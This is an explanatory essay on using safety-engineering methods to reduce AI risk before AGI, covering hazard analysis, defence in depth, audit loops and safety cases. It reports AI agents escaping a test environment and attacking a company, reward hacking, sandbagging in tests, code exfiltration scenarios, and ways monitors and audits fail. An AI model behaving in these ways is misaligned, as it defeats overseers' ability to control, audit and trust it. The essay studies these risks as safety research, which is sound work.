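# Can safety engineering buy time as AGI arrives? The case for and against

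## What does it mean for safety engineering to buy time?

Safety engineering means identifying in advance how a system could cause harm, adding safeguards to make that harm unlikely, testing them, and monitoring the system after it enters service. Aviation and nuclear power rely heavily on it because a single accident can kill many people. Since about 2010, some researchers have proposed applying similar methods to advanced AI, and AI companies took up the idea in 2025 and 2026. One argument for doing so is that it would buy time. Even if these methods cannot make very capable AI safe permanently, they might prevent disaster until someone finds methods that can.

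The argument concerns systems at or near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions differ in how much they require. MIRI (2014), a research institute that works on the theory of safe AI, required a machine that could adapt to a very wide range of situations and consistently achieve its goals in them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

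AI research is intellectual work, so a system near that level can do a good part of it. The transition period begins when AI automates much of AI research. It ends when people either manage the dangers of AI reliably or can no longer manage them at all. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that a feedback loop will start during this period. Automated research would yield more numerous and more efficient AI systems, which would then do more research. Developers would have very little calendar time to notice and react to a problem. Amodei (2026), writing as head of the AI company Anthropic, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that such a loop was starting across the industry and that progress had been drastically faster since roughly that summer.

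### Three things people mean by it

In the plainest sense, buying time means delaying the first catastrophe. Suppose a company releases a new model every four months, and its AI systems have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, given that none has happened yet (both figures are invented). This monthly chance is called the hazard rate. Over a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 22 percent. If the company's engineers add monitoring and access controls that halve the hazard rate, the yearly chance falls to about 11 percent. If the hazard rate stayed constant, halving it would double the average wait for the first catastrophe from 50 months to 100. This work doesn't slow AI development. The company still releases three models that year on the same dates, and AGI arrives on the same day as before.

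Others mean that dangerous capability arrives later because a developer holds a system back. In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez urged more safety researchers to work on buying time, by which they mainly meant lengthening timelines to AGI. In their favourite example, a laboratory is about to deploy a very powerful model when a test reveals misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions. The laboratory slows down and warns the others. They noted that such a test may also prevent a disaster directly, by stopping the release of the system that would have caused it. But stopping a release may not buy time. A company that withholds a model from its customers but keeps using it for its own research removes some dangers without delaying the next model at all, which is a serious gap during the transition period.

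A third sense of buying time is getting more safety work done before each step in capability, whether or not that step comes later. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next stage's AIs will not destroy humanity. Developers can get more safety work done by slowing down, by moving staff and computers from capability research to safety research, or by getting better help from AI. A two-year delay in which nobody does any safety work buys no time in this sense.

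Shah and colleagues rely on something close to the third sense. They assume that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large jumps in general capabilities, but they assume nothing about how fast progress will be in calendar time. If so, developers could test their safeguards on each generation of systems before the next arrives, even during rapid acceleration, but only if testing accelerates too.

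Different engineering tools buy time in different senses. A monitor that catches a dangerous action mostly postpones the first catastrophe. A rule requiring a safety case before release can delay a system's release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Neither the monitor nor the rule guarantees any extra safety research.

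### Risk that waits and risk that comes with the move

Whether more time is good depends on the kind of risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the standard short account. A state risk builds up with the time spent in some condition. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, so anyone exposed to such a risk has a reason to end the exposure quickly. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The usual example is building AI that surpasses people. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk of AI itself, which weakens the case for hurrying.

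The transition period involves both state risk and step risk. A company that runs its current models behind its current safeguards takes a state risk, and the total risk grows with each month it continues. Moving to the first system that clearly outclasses its human overseers carries a step risk. Better safeguards in daily operation lower the state risk. Preparation can lower the step risk, but waiting without preparing does not.

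This means that delay adds risk of its own. Suppose the step carries a 30 percent chance of disaster and the world could take it now or a year from now. At a state risk of 1 percent per month, the year of waiting carries about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe, so waiting lowers the total risk only if work done during that year brings the step risk below about 21 percent. If engineers first cut the state risk to 0.1 percent per month, the break-even point rises to about 29 percent, and almost any useful research justifies the wait. Here the first and third senses of buying time support each other, because a lower hazard rate makes it less dangerous to go slowly.

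### What the time is for

Amodei thinks there was no good way to use extra time in 2023, when people first called for a pause, because models were then too weak to show the problems that mattered. The models of 2026 do show them, and he argues that an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express' report on his essay, lists his other uses for the time: "operational excellence", more testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

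Another plan is to hand much of the safety research to AI. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow for the task, and that serious effort should go into making automated alignment researchers safe. If that works, a month of research late in the process could be worth far more than a month today. Larsen and colleagues guessed that a year of alignment research with AI assistants might be worth five to ten times as much as a year without them, and added that researchers near the end would also know which kind of system they had to make safe. But somebody has to establish that the assistants are trustworthy before relying on their work, which also takes time.

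Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the time for diplomacy. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to signal seriousness to China, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China could cover. An engineering measure that bought six months would provide a large part of the time Amodei asks for, but on Lifland's estimate it would be useful mainly if it led to a treaty.

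Finally, some decisions belong to the public, and Amodei wants time for deliberation over how society uses the technology. In June 2026 he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello, while very powerful AI might be only a year or two away. Legislatures can use more calendar time but gain little from faster safety research inside the companies. The second sense of buying time therefore matters here, as does the first insofar as a catastrophe would cut the deliberation short.

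### From a research proposal to company policy

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, coined the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in 2010, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). The fullest early statement of the idea was *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012). It argued against machine ethics, a field that mostly debated which school of human ethics to install in a machine. It held that rules of conduct would fail because a system smarter than its makers could get around them, and a system more powerful than the state would have no reason to fear punishment. It recommended that engineers instead give AI goals that serve people and stay the same when the system redesigns itself, preferably with a mathematical proof.

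Their "grand challenge" was to develop a safety mechanism that still works after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human interference. They did not claim to know how to build one. Löb's theorem might even make it impossible for an AI to prove its successor safe. They summarised the theorem, a result in logic, as showing that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that it is sound.

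This is very different from how engineers certify an airliner, but the idea of buying time already appears in what Yampolskiy and Fox wrote about confinement, the practice of sealing an AI off from the outside world. They suggested asking a confined system only "safe questions", where people supply the possible answers and can check the result without its help. For example, a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, each needing three years of work to test, could ask the AI which to try first. A bad answer would waste three years, and the reply is so short that the AI can hardly hide a message in it. They considered any such confinement a stopgap that might fail against a superintelligence but might be useful until one arose. They also called for review boards, like those in medicine, that would buy time in the second sense by using their power to restrict research that could lead to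 AGI.

By 2016, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker were looking to cybersecurity for methods, and judged that some ways of testing software would carry over to AI and others probably would not. In 2025, Shah and colleagues reversed the priorities of the 2012 paper. They granted that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubted that these would be ready in time, since they found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. So they chose measures that developers can quickly add to their existing process for building models.

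They also described the limits of ordinary safety engineering. An AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Standard practices such as testing can drastically reduce such mistakes. Misuse and misalignment are harder to prevent because they involve an adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI itself in misalignment. Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that does what they intend. In case that fails, they also monitor the model and limit its access, as a security team would with an employee it does not trust. The plan covers the next few steps in capability and leaves superintelligence to later work, so whoever relies on it is counting on having something better by the time those steps are over.

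Anthropic's chief executive makes the most confident version of the general claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that how people build and govern AI heavily affects the size of the risks, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He rejects a pause and calls instead for slower capability development.

### The case in four premises

Put as an argument, the case for using safety engineering to get through the transition period runs as follows.

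1. The methods lower the risk of catastrophe from frontier AI.
2. The reduction lasts long enough to matter.
3. People use the time well.
4. Competitors do not cancel the gain.

Someone who accepts only the first two can still favour the methods, since a lower chance of catastrophe is valuable in itself. The claim that the methods help the world reach lasting safety depends on all four.

Critics of the first premise doubt that the methods fit systems whose workings nobody fully understands and that may behave differently in use than in testing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the view he opposes "the operational excellence theory of alignment". He disputes that good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

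The second premise is harder to defend as models become more capable. A safeguard that contains this year's model may not contain next year's, in which case the reduction lasts only months. The postponed failure could also come from a stronger system and do more damage than the earlier one would have.

As for the third, companies may use the time to advance capabilities, or take a quiet year as proof that the danger was never real. Given Lifland's estimate, there may also be too little time even if it is used well.

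The objection to the fourth is that developers are racing, and each gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. Larsen and colleagues conceded that slowing the leading laboratories could let a less careful developer reach AGI first, and Larsen thought this was the best argument against their proposal. They estimated that the leaders were more than six months ahead. Carlsmith points out that a developer that slows down alone has only as much time as its lead gives it. The gain can also disappear without a careless rival, if a company that has made its models safer uses the safety margin to release the next one sooner.

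## Which engineering methods would be borrowed, and how does each hold off harm?

Engineers cannot guard against a danger nobody has noticed, so they start with hazard analysis, the search for ways a system could do harm. The older techniques concentrate on broken parts. To build a fault tree, for instance, an analyst starts from an accident and works back to the component failures that could have produced it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered several of these techniques for AI agents that work inside the companies that build them, and set them aside. A fault tree needs a clear triggering event, and people may lose control of an AI system gradually, without one. Harm can also arise when every part works. For example, a monitor might flag an agent's dangerous change to a company's code, and a reviewer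 might read the alert half an hour later, as planned, when the agent had needed only ten minutes to finish.

Carlucci and colleagues turned instead to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and used in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. It is based on the idea that accidents happen when people and machines fail to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not a part breaks.

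### One hazard from start to finish

An STPA starts by listing losses, the outcomes that the people responsible refuse to accept. Carlucci and colleagues imagined a typical frontier AI company, based on public documents, where an AI agent writes software and can change the company's own code. They listed six losses and concentrated on two, the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code.

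The next step is to identify hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The researchers found eight. In the one they labelled H-4, the safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. This mismatch need not hurt anyone today, but while it lasts the company depends on luck to avoid a loss.

Turning a hazard round gives a safety constraint, a condition that has to hold to keep the system out of that state. For H-4 there are three:

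- Safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times.
- If the model outgrows them, the company must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what the current ones can cover.
- If losses have already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit everything it did in the meantime and repair the damage. The model stays off until the company has validated the safeguards against the abilities it showed.

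To find out how a company could fail to meet these constraints, the analysts draw its control structure, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. In this example, a safety and security team can shut down the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. Software engineers give the agent its tasks, set its permissions and can also shut it down. The agent controls the code it writes. Each controller acts on its beliefs about what it controls, called a "process model", which can be out of date.

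For every order in the diagram, the analysts ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong moment, or continues it for the wrong length of time. Each case where the answer is yes counts as an unsafe control action. Carlucci and colleagues examined seven kinds of order and listed 22 unsafe control actions. For example, the safety team could leave a dangerous agent running, shut it down too late, or shut down an agent that was working normally.

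The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. In the case of the late shutdown, the safety team may see the danger but lose time waiting for approval, the alert may sit in a queue, or other automated systems may pick up the harmful output before the shutdown takes effect. The remedy depends on the cause. A team that waits for approval needs the authority to act alone, while a backlog of alerts needs more reviewers or a slower agent.

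H-4 can arise in several ways. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that people may design safeguards for a weaker system than the one they have, either because new abilities emerged unnoticed or because the model performed below its real ability in tests. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) Carlucci and colleagues describe a more routine cause, in which a company replaces its model overnight but keeps running monitors calibrated to the old one.

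Detecting the mismatch helps only if someone has the power to respond. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed published safety frameworks, company reports and laws to find who is responsible for each safeguard. They found an executive role that can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but no named role with the authority to pause or restrict a model already in use. They acknowledge that companies may have such a role and not disclose it.

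Meeting the H-4 constraints, by either upgrading the safeguards or restricting the model, could postpone the first catastrophe. Restricting the model could also delay the development of dangerous capabilities, because this model works on the company's own software and research.

### Evidence from the applied studies

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, had analysed a similar agent a year earlier, with sensitive code as the asset to protect. He listed six losses, drew on a set of 18 hazards and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. In one case, the team responsible for a shutdown detects an attempt to send code out of the company but delays because of commercial pressure to finish a high-priority research job.

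Barrett and colleagues considered only the simplest case, in which humans oversee an AI system already in operation, and made a table of AI-related causes that other analysts can use as prompts. They tried it on an example with one loss and one hazard, an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI reads chats for signs of a bomb plot. Only Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, ran a trained system. They adapted the method to a simulated delivery drone and identified four losses and three hazards, along with four unsafe control actions in the part of the flight where the drone must avoid obstacles.

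None of these four studies measured how much harm STPA prevents, or compared what it and a rival method missed on the same system. Mylius came closest, by checking his results against an existing safety case sketch for the same kind of agent. He found causes that the sketch did not make explicit, but the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and he grants that another systematic method might have found the same causes. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and catching these at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight and concerns ordinary service failures.

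The number of scenarios an analysis produces is a poor substitute for a measured hazard rate. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and had a separate instance of the model group them into roughly 30 types. They warn that this kind of help can skew which scenarios people consider, and that different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They also declined to rank the hazards by severity or likelihood. There is no established method for breaking a loss of control into steps and assigning each a probability, and no past catastrophe has supplied data. A company that uses STPA therefore gets a list of things to fix, but no estimate of its hazard rate before or after fixing them. The studies do support the more modest claim that a structured search finds causes that existing safety arguments and tests of the model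 alone can miss.

Mylius also thinks that dividing the analysis into small tasks that people can check could let AI systems do part of the work. If they did it reliably, developers would get more safety analysis done before each new model, which matters most when models arrive quickly.

It is unclear how capable a system the method can handle, and Barrett and colleagues call its use on AGI an open question. If a system is uncontrollable, no analyst can draw an effective control structure for it. They argue that trying to draw one could still be useful, because it might show designers that they should not build the system.

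### Safety margins

Engineers try to keep a system away from its point of failure by leaving a safety margin, a gap between the worst conditions they expect and the worst the system can withstand. If the system learned its behaviour in training, somebody first has to find out where it fails.

Senczyszyn and colleagues did this by adding wind to their simulation. The drone got around an obstacle in every flight in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95 percent at 4.5 metres per second, 55 percent at 9, and 40 percent at 18. The researchers concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those it had met in training.

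That limit leaves no real margin, because it is the lowest wind speed at which the drone failed. If the 95 percent comes from 20 flights, the number whose paths the researchers plotted, it represents one failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five. Even in still air, the drone sometimes flew closer to a tree than the quarter-metre minimum. The researchers then added windier stages to the training but have not published how the retrained drone performed.

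For frontier AI, the margin would be the gap between the most capable model that a company's safeguards can handle and the model it is running. If the company expects its models to close that gap in eight months, it can underestimate a model somewhat during that time without disaster. If automated research doubles the pace of progress, the same gap lasts only four months, so a margin lasts the shortest time in the transition period, when developers need it most. By itself, a margin postpones the first catastrophe. It also delays capability if the company preserves the margin by holding back the next model until its safeguards are far enough ahead. That rule is hard to apply because engineers cannot express a model's capacity for harm in a single number, as they can with wind speed.

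### Safeguards that fail together

When engineers cannot make one safeguard reliable enough, they use defence in depth, which means arranging several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate its appeal with ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with one technique.

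Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for cases between these extremes. Three safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail together 0.1 percent of the time if they are independent. Now suppose that one in ten of each safeguard's failures has a cause that defeats all three at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. This fraction is beta. The common cause occurs 1 percent of the time, and each safeguard has a further 9 percent chance of failing separately. Three separate failures coincide about 0.07 percent of the time. In total, all three safeguards fail together about 1.1 percent of the time, nearly eleven times the figure for independent safeguards.

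In general, if *n* safeguards each fail with probability *q*, the chance that all of them fail is approximately βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ. With *q* at 10 percent, this gives:

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if beta is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.00% |

Adding a fourth or a sixth safeguard of the same kind barely helps, because the common cause alone leaves a 1 percent chance that they all fail together. Halving beta helps more, cutting the total chance that three safeguards all fail to about 0.6 percent.

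The difference greatly affects how much time the safeguards buy. Suppose something dangerous tests all three once a month. A company that believed them independent would expect an average wait of about 83 years before all three failed together. With the common cause, the average wait is under eight years.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often choose a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The arithmetic supports this. Two safeguards from the table fail together 1.8 percent of the time. Adding a third of the same kind lowers the chance that all three fail together to 1.07 percent. Adding instead a safeguard that fails 30 percent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, lowers it to 0.54 percent.

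It is therefore important to know whether AI safeguards share causes of failure, and Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work devoted to this question. They compared seven alignment techniques, from training on human feedback to a proposed AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. One condition is that developers are unwilling to accept the "safety tax", the performance or money they lose by using a technique. Another is a very large or sudden jump in capability, since some techniques may work only up to a certain level. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure conditions, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and gives no value for beta. It also leaves out monitoring and testing, which they think are promising additional layers because they work so differently from alignment techniques.

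Shared causes can also develop through office routine. Carlucci and colleagues examined this with a second technique, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which analysts use to trace how normal variation in people's work can add up to an accident. In their imagined company, one set of policies governs the agent's permissions, the review of its code and the thresholds for alerts. Over the months, busy staff grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the amount of AI-written code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but each also weakens a safeguard, so problems that one layer used to stop can now pass through all of them. The researchers worked from public documents and have not confirmed that this happens at any real company.

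An agent's code arrives with the agent's own explanation of it. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code does what the agent claims, which makes the review less independent than it looks.

Even a good estimate of beta would have limits, because the model treats failures as random events and engineers estimate beta from the records of similar equipment. Misuse and misalignment involve an adversary, as Shah and colleagues stressed, and an adversary can look for the weakness that all the safeguards share. Defence in depth only postpones the first catastrophe. It does not slow capability growth or advance safety research, and common causes may make the delay much shorter than simple multiplication suggests.

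### Bumpers

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* applies the idea of several lines of defence to training itself. The title refers to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers may not know how to produce an aligned model on the first attempt, but the essay argues that they can catch a misaligned one and try again.

Developers would fine-tune a model and audit it with several methods at once, including behavioural tests and inspection of its internal workings. If an audit found a warning sign, they would look for the approximate cause, go back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, change something and train again, repeating this until the audits found nothing wrong. If the model kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment looks so hard. They would keep monitoring the model after release and search for a cause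 again if serious warning signs appeared.

In one small example, Anthropic reports that it tested partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 and found signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Adjusting the training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

No single audit would be reliable enough, but the essay claims that about half a dozen well-built, "largely-independent" audits should detect any potentially catastrophic misalignment in systems roughly as capable as human experts. Much depends on that independence, because audits that share a weakness can all fail together. Anthropic proposes to test it by having researchers who know all the audits try to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the audits need work. Failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be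 misaligned in ways the researchers never tried.

Repeating the loop also weakens the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the audits pass every aligned model and also pass 5 percent of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, the developer would typically need about two attempts to get a pass, and about 5 percent of the models that pass would be misaligned. If only one attempt in twenty produces an aligned model, the developer would typically need about ten attempts, and nearly half of the models that pass would be misaligned. A long run of failed audits is therefore a reason to distrust the model that finally passes.

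This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the audits remain equally good throughout. In practice, the developer chooses each change in response to what the audits caught, which favours models whose faults the audits miss. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and thinks that a developer with excellent versions of every audit might plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening the audits much. With only two or three audits and bad luck, it thinks a handful of repetitions could end in failure.

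Anthropic expects the plan's assumptions to start failing once models reason about AI safety much better than people do, since such models might evade the audits in ways that no human tester would think of. By then, it hopes, trustworthy AI systems will be doing a significant part of the safety work. The bumpers thus buy time mainly in the sense that more safety research gets done before the next step in capability. Each round of retraining also delays a release, sometimes at great expense, and Anthropic says the plan depends on competitors and regulators leaving developers enough time for it.

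### Incidents and near misses

Accident investigation is one of the oldest sources of knowledge in safety engineering, but a catastrophe may leave no second chance to apply what was learned, so engineers also collect reports of near misses. Mylius defines a near miss as an unplanned and unacceptable event that caused no loss but could have done so in different conditions. If there were a hundred near misses for every catastrophe, a company with a hazard rate of 2 percent a month would see about two near misses a month, which is enough to learn from.

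A completed STPA makes the reports more useful. Investigators have applied CAST, its companion method for investigating accidents, to the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. They start from the same kind of control diagram and look for the orders that went wrong and the beliefs behind them. If an AI agent causes trouble along a path the analysts had thought impossible, the company knows which assumption to correct and which safeguards depended on it. Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, warn against fixing only what set off an accident. Weaknesses tend to build up in an organisation long before something triggers them, so investigators also need to ask how the organisation let them build up.

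AI companies have plenty of possible incidents to investigate. Carlucci and colleagues cite a report from OpenAI that its monitoring of internal coding agents passed on about 1,000 moderately serious alerts for further investigation in five months. They also quote Anthropic's statement that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Carlucci and colleagues could not find in the public documents who inside a company is responsible for making these reports.

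Mylius proposes that companies share their loss scenarios with governments, which could use them to write and rehearse emergency plans. Anthropic, in its bumpers essay, wants developers to publish what they learn from each warning sign so that others can avoid the same mistake. Lessons from one company's near miss could then lower the hazard rate at all of them.

Companies can easily misread a fall in reported near misses, which may mean that the system has become safer or that staff have stopped reporting. Barrett and colleagues describe overseers who relax their rules after a quiet period that was due to luck. A company that tracks near misses has some protection against this, since it may see them rising before any accident happens.

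Reporting helps researchers get more safety work done because it shows them where to look. It postpones a catastrophe only if someone fixes the fault. It delays capability only if a near miss alarms a developer enough to hold a system back, as the failed test did in Larsen and colleagues' favoured example.

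## Can a safety case hold back a system that has not been shown to be safe?

A safety case holds work back until the developer has argued that the system is safe and a reviewer has accepted the argument. With hazard analysis or incident reporting, by contrast, a company carries on until somebody finds a reason to stop. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the proposal, assumes that a system is unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing case that it is safe.

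This matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose a company tests a new model for signs that it would sabotage safety research, and the results are ambiguous. If the company needs a safety case to go ahead, it has to wait for better tests, which might take months to develop, whereas it would go ahead now if it stopped only for evidence of danger. Because the lack of a safety argument is enough to stop the work, safety cases can delay dangerous capability more directly than any of the methods above.

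### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues sketched a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account could use. In simplified form, it looks like this:

| Part | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. |
| Argument | The model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it lacks the necessary abilities. |
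| Evidence | Experts' views on which abilities are necessary, test results for each one, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model do harm, and a forecast of how far users could improve it. |
| Context | The model's size and training, who has access, and the monitoring in place. The case lapses once improvements to the model exceed a stated allowance. |

A safety case includes an argument that an ordinary test report leaves out. Low test scores support the safety claim only if the experts named the right abilities to test for, the tests would have revealed those abilities, and users can't add them later. A reviewer who doubts any of these conditions can reject the case even while accepting the scores.

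A safety case also requires more from AI companies than the safety frameworks they already publish. A framework typically sets capability thresholds for all of a company's models and lists the precautions the company will take when a model crosses one. The company can follow its framework exactly even if the thresholds are in the wrong place. To make a safety case, it must explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough.

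The argument in the table stops working once a model acquires a dangerous ability. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use the ability to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to show this reliably for systems with much more dangerous capabilities. A strict rule would hold back such systems until researchers found out how. It would also give the developer a commercial reason to pay for that research, because its next product would depend on it.

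### Reactors and oil platforms

British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Nuclear plant operators needed a licence and had to justify the safety of their plant to inspectors. Many other industries relied instead on design rules, which an engineer could satisfy item by item without asking whether the whole installation was safe.

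On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The resulting leak caused an explosion and fires that killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations made in 1992 put this into law.

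Under the new rules, existing platforms could keep producing oil while their safety cases were prepared and reviewed. Operators had until November 1993 to submit the cases, and the regulator had until November 1995 to accept them. Two years is a short time in the life of an oil platform, but a company that releases an AI model every four months would release six in that time. A similar grace period for AI could use up much of the transition to AGI before a regulator rejected its first safety case.

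Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, partly because such accidents are rare, though most practitioners consider the method effective. That opinion gives AI developers some reason to try safety cases, but no estimate of how much the method would lower their hazard rate.

### What AI researchers left out

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and basic idea of the safety case but too little of the method. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until they retire the system. Most AI work on safety cases instead concerns whether a company may release a model it has already built.

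They compare this with aerospace. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one piece of the evidence. For a frontier model, the developer might change the training to limit what the model can do with biological weapons. Before anyone builds a new kind of model, managers might also consider whether its reasoning would be harder to read.

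Feakins and colleagues also criticize how researchers write the arguments in safety cases. One published template places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. They also object to a proposal to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit the particular system and its setting.

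If AI researchers leave out the methods that other industries use, they cannot rely on those industries' experience to justify safety cases for AI. This criticism is fair, but making a safety case is also much harder for AI than for aerospace. An engineer can calculate how much a thicker beam will strengthen a wing, while an AI developer often cannot predict what a change in training will do. A full record of design decisions would therefore be less useful for judging the safety of a model than the safety of an aircraft.

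The focus on release is a more serious problem for anyone who wants delay, because a company refused permission to release a model could still use it to build the next one.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier checkpoint, calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded according to how well it does. Two months before the proposal, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

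The documentation would ideally be a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because complex new behaviour appears at each level of capability. A run could therefore go ahead without a full safety case, and OpenAI has left itself room to decide how far short the documentation can fall.

The documents would cover three kinds of safeguard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, for alignment, developers would look for training tasks that reward cheating. They would also track whether the model recognises when someone is testing it, and set thresholds that block further progress. For containment, they would use partly trained models to attack the sealed training environments, then close any gaps they find. For monitoring, an urgent alert would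 go to a person on call and could pause the run automatically.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the rules for judging a safety case. Once the case is complete, another staff member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to check the case's contents.

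Approval is also provisional. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run. After a serious misalignment incident, it must investigate the cause and publish what it learned.

In September, the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. By November, OpenAI reported broader checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. By OpenAI's own assessment, its new requirements, including safety cases, slow its releases.

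Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the September guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubted that all of them together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worried about listing risks one by one, which offers no protection against a danger nobody thought to list. He would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. Otherwise a company could read a string of blocked attempts as evidence that its case was sound.

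### Writing towards the answer

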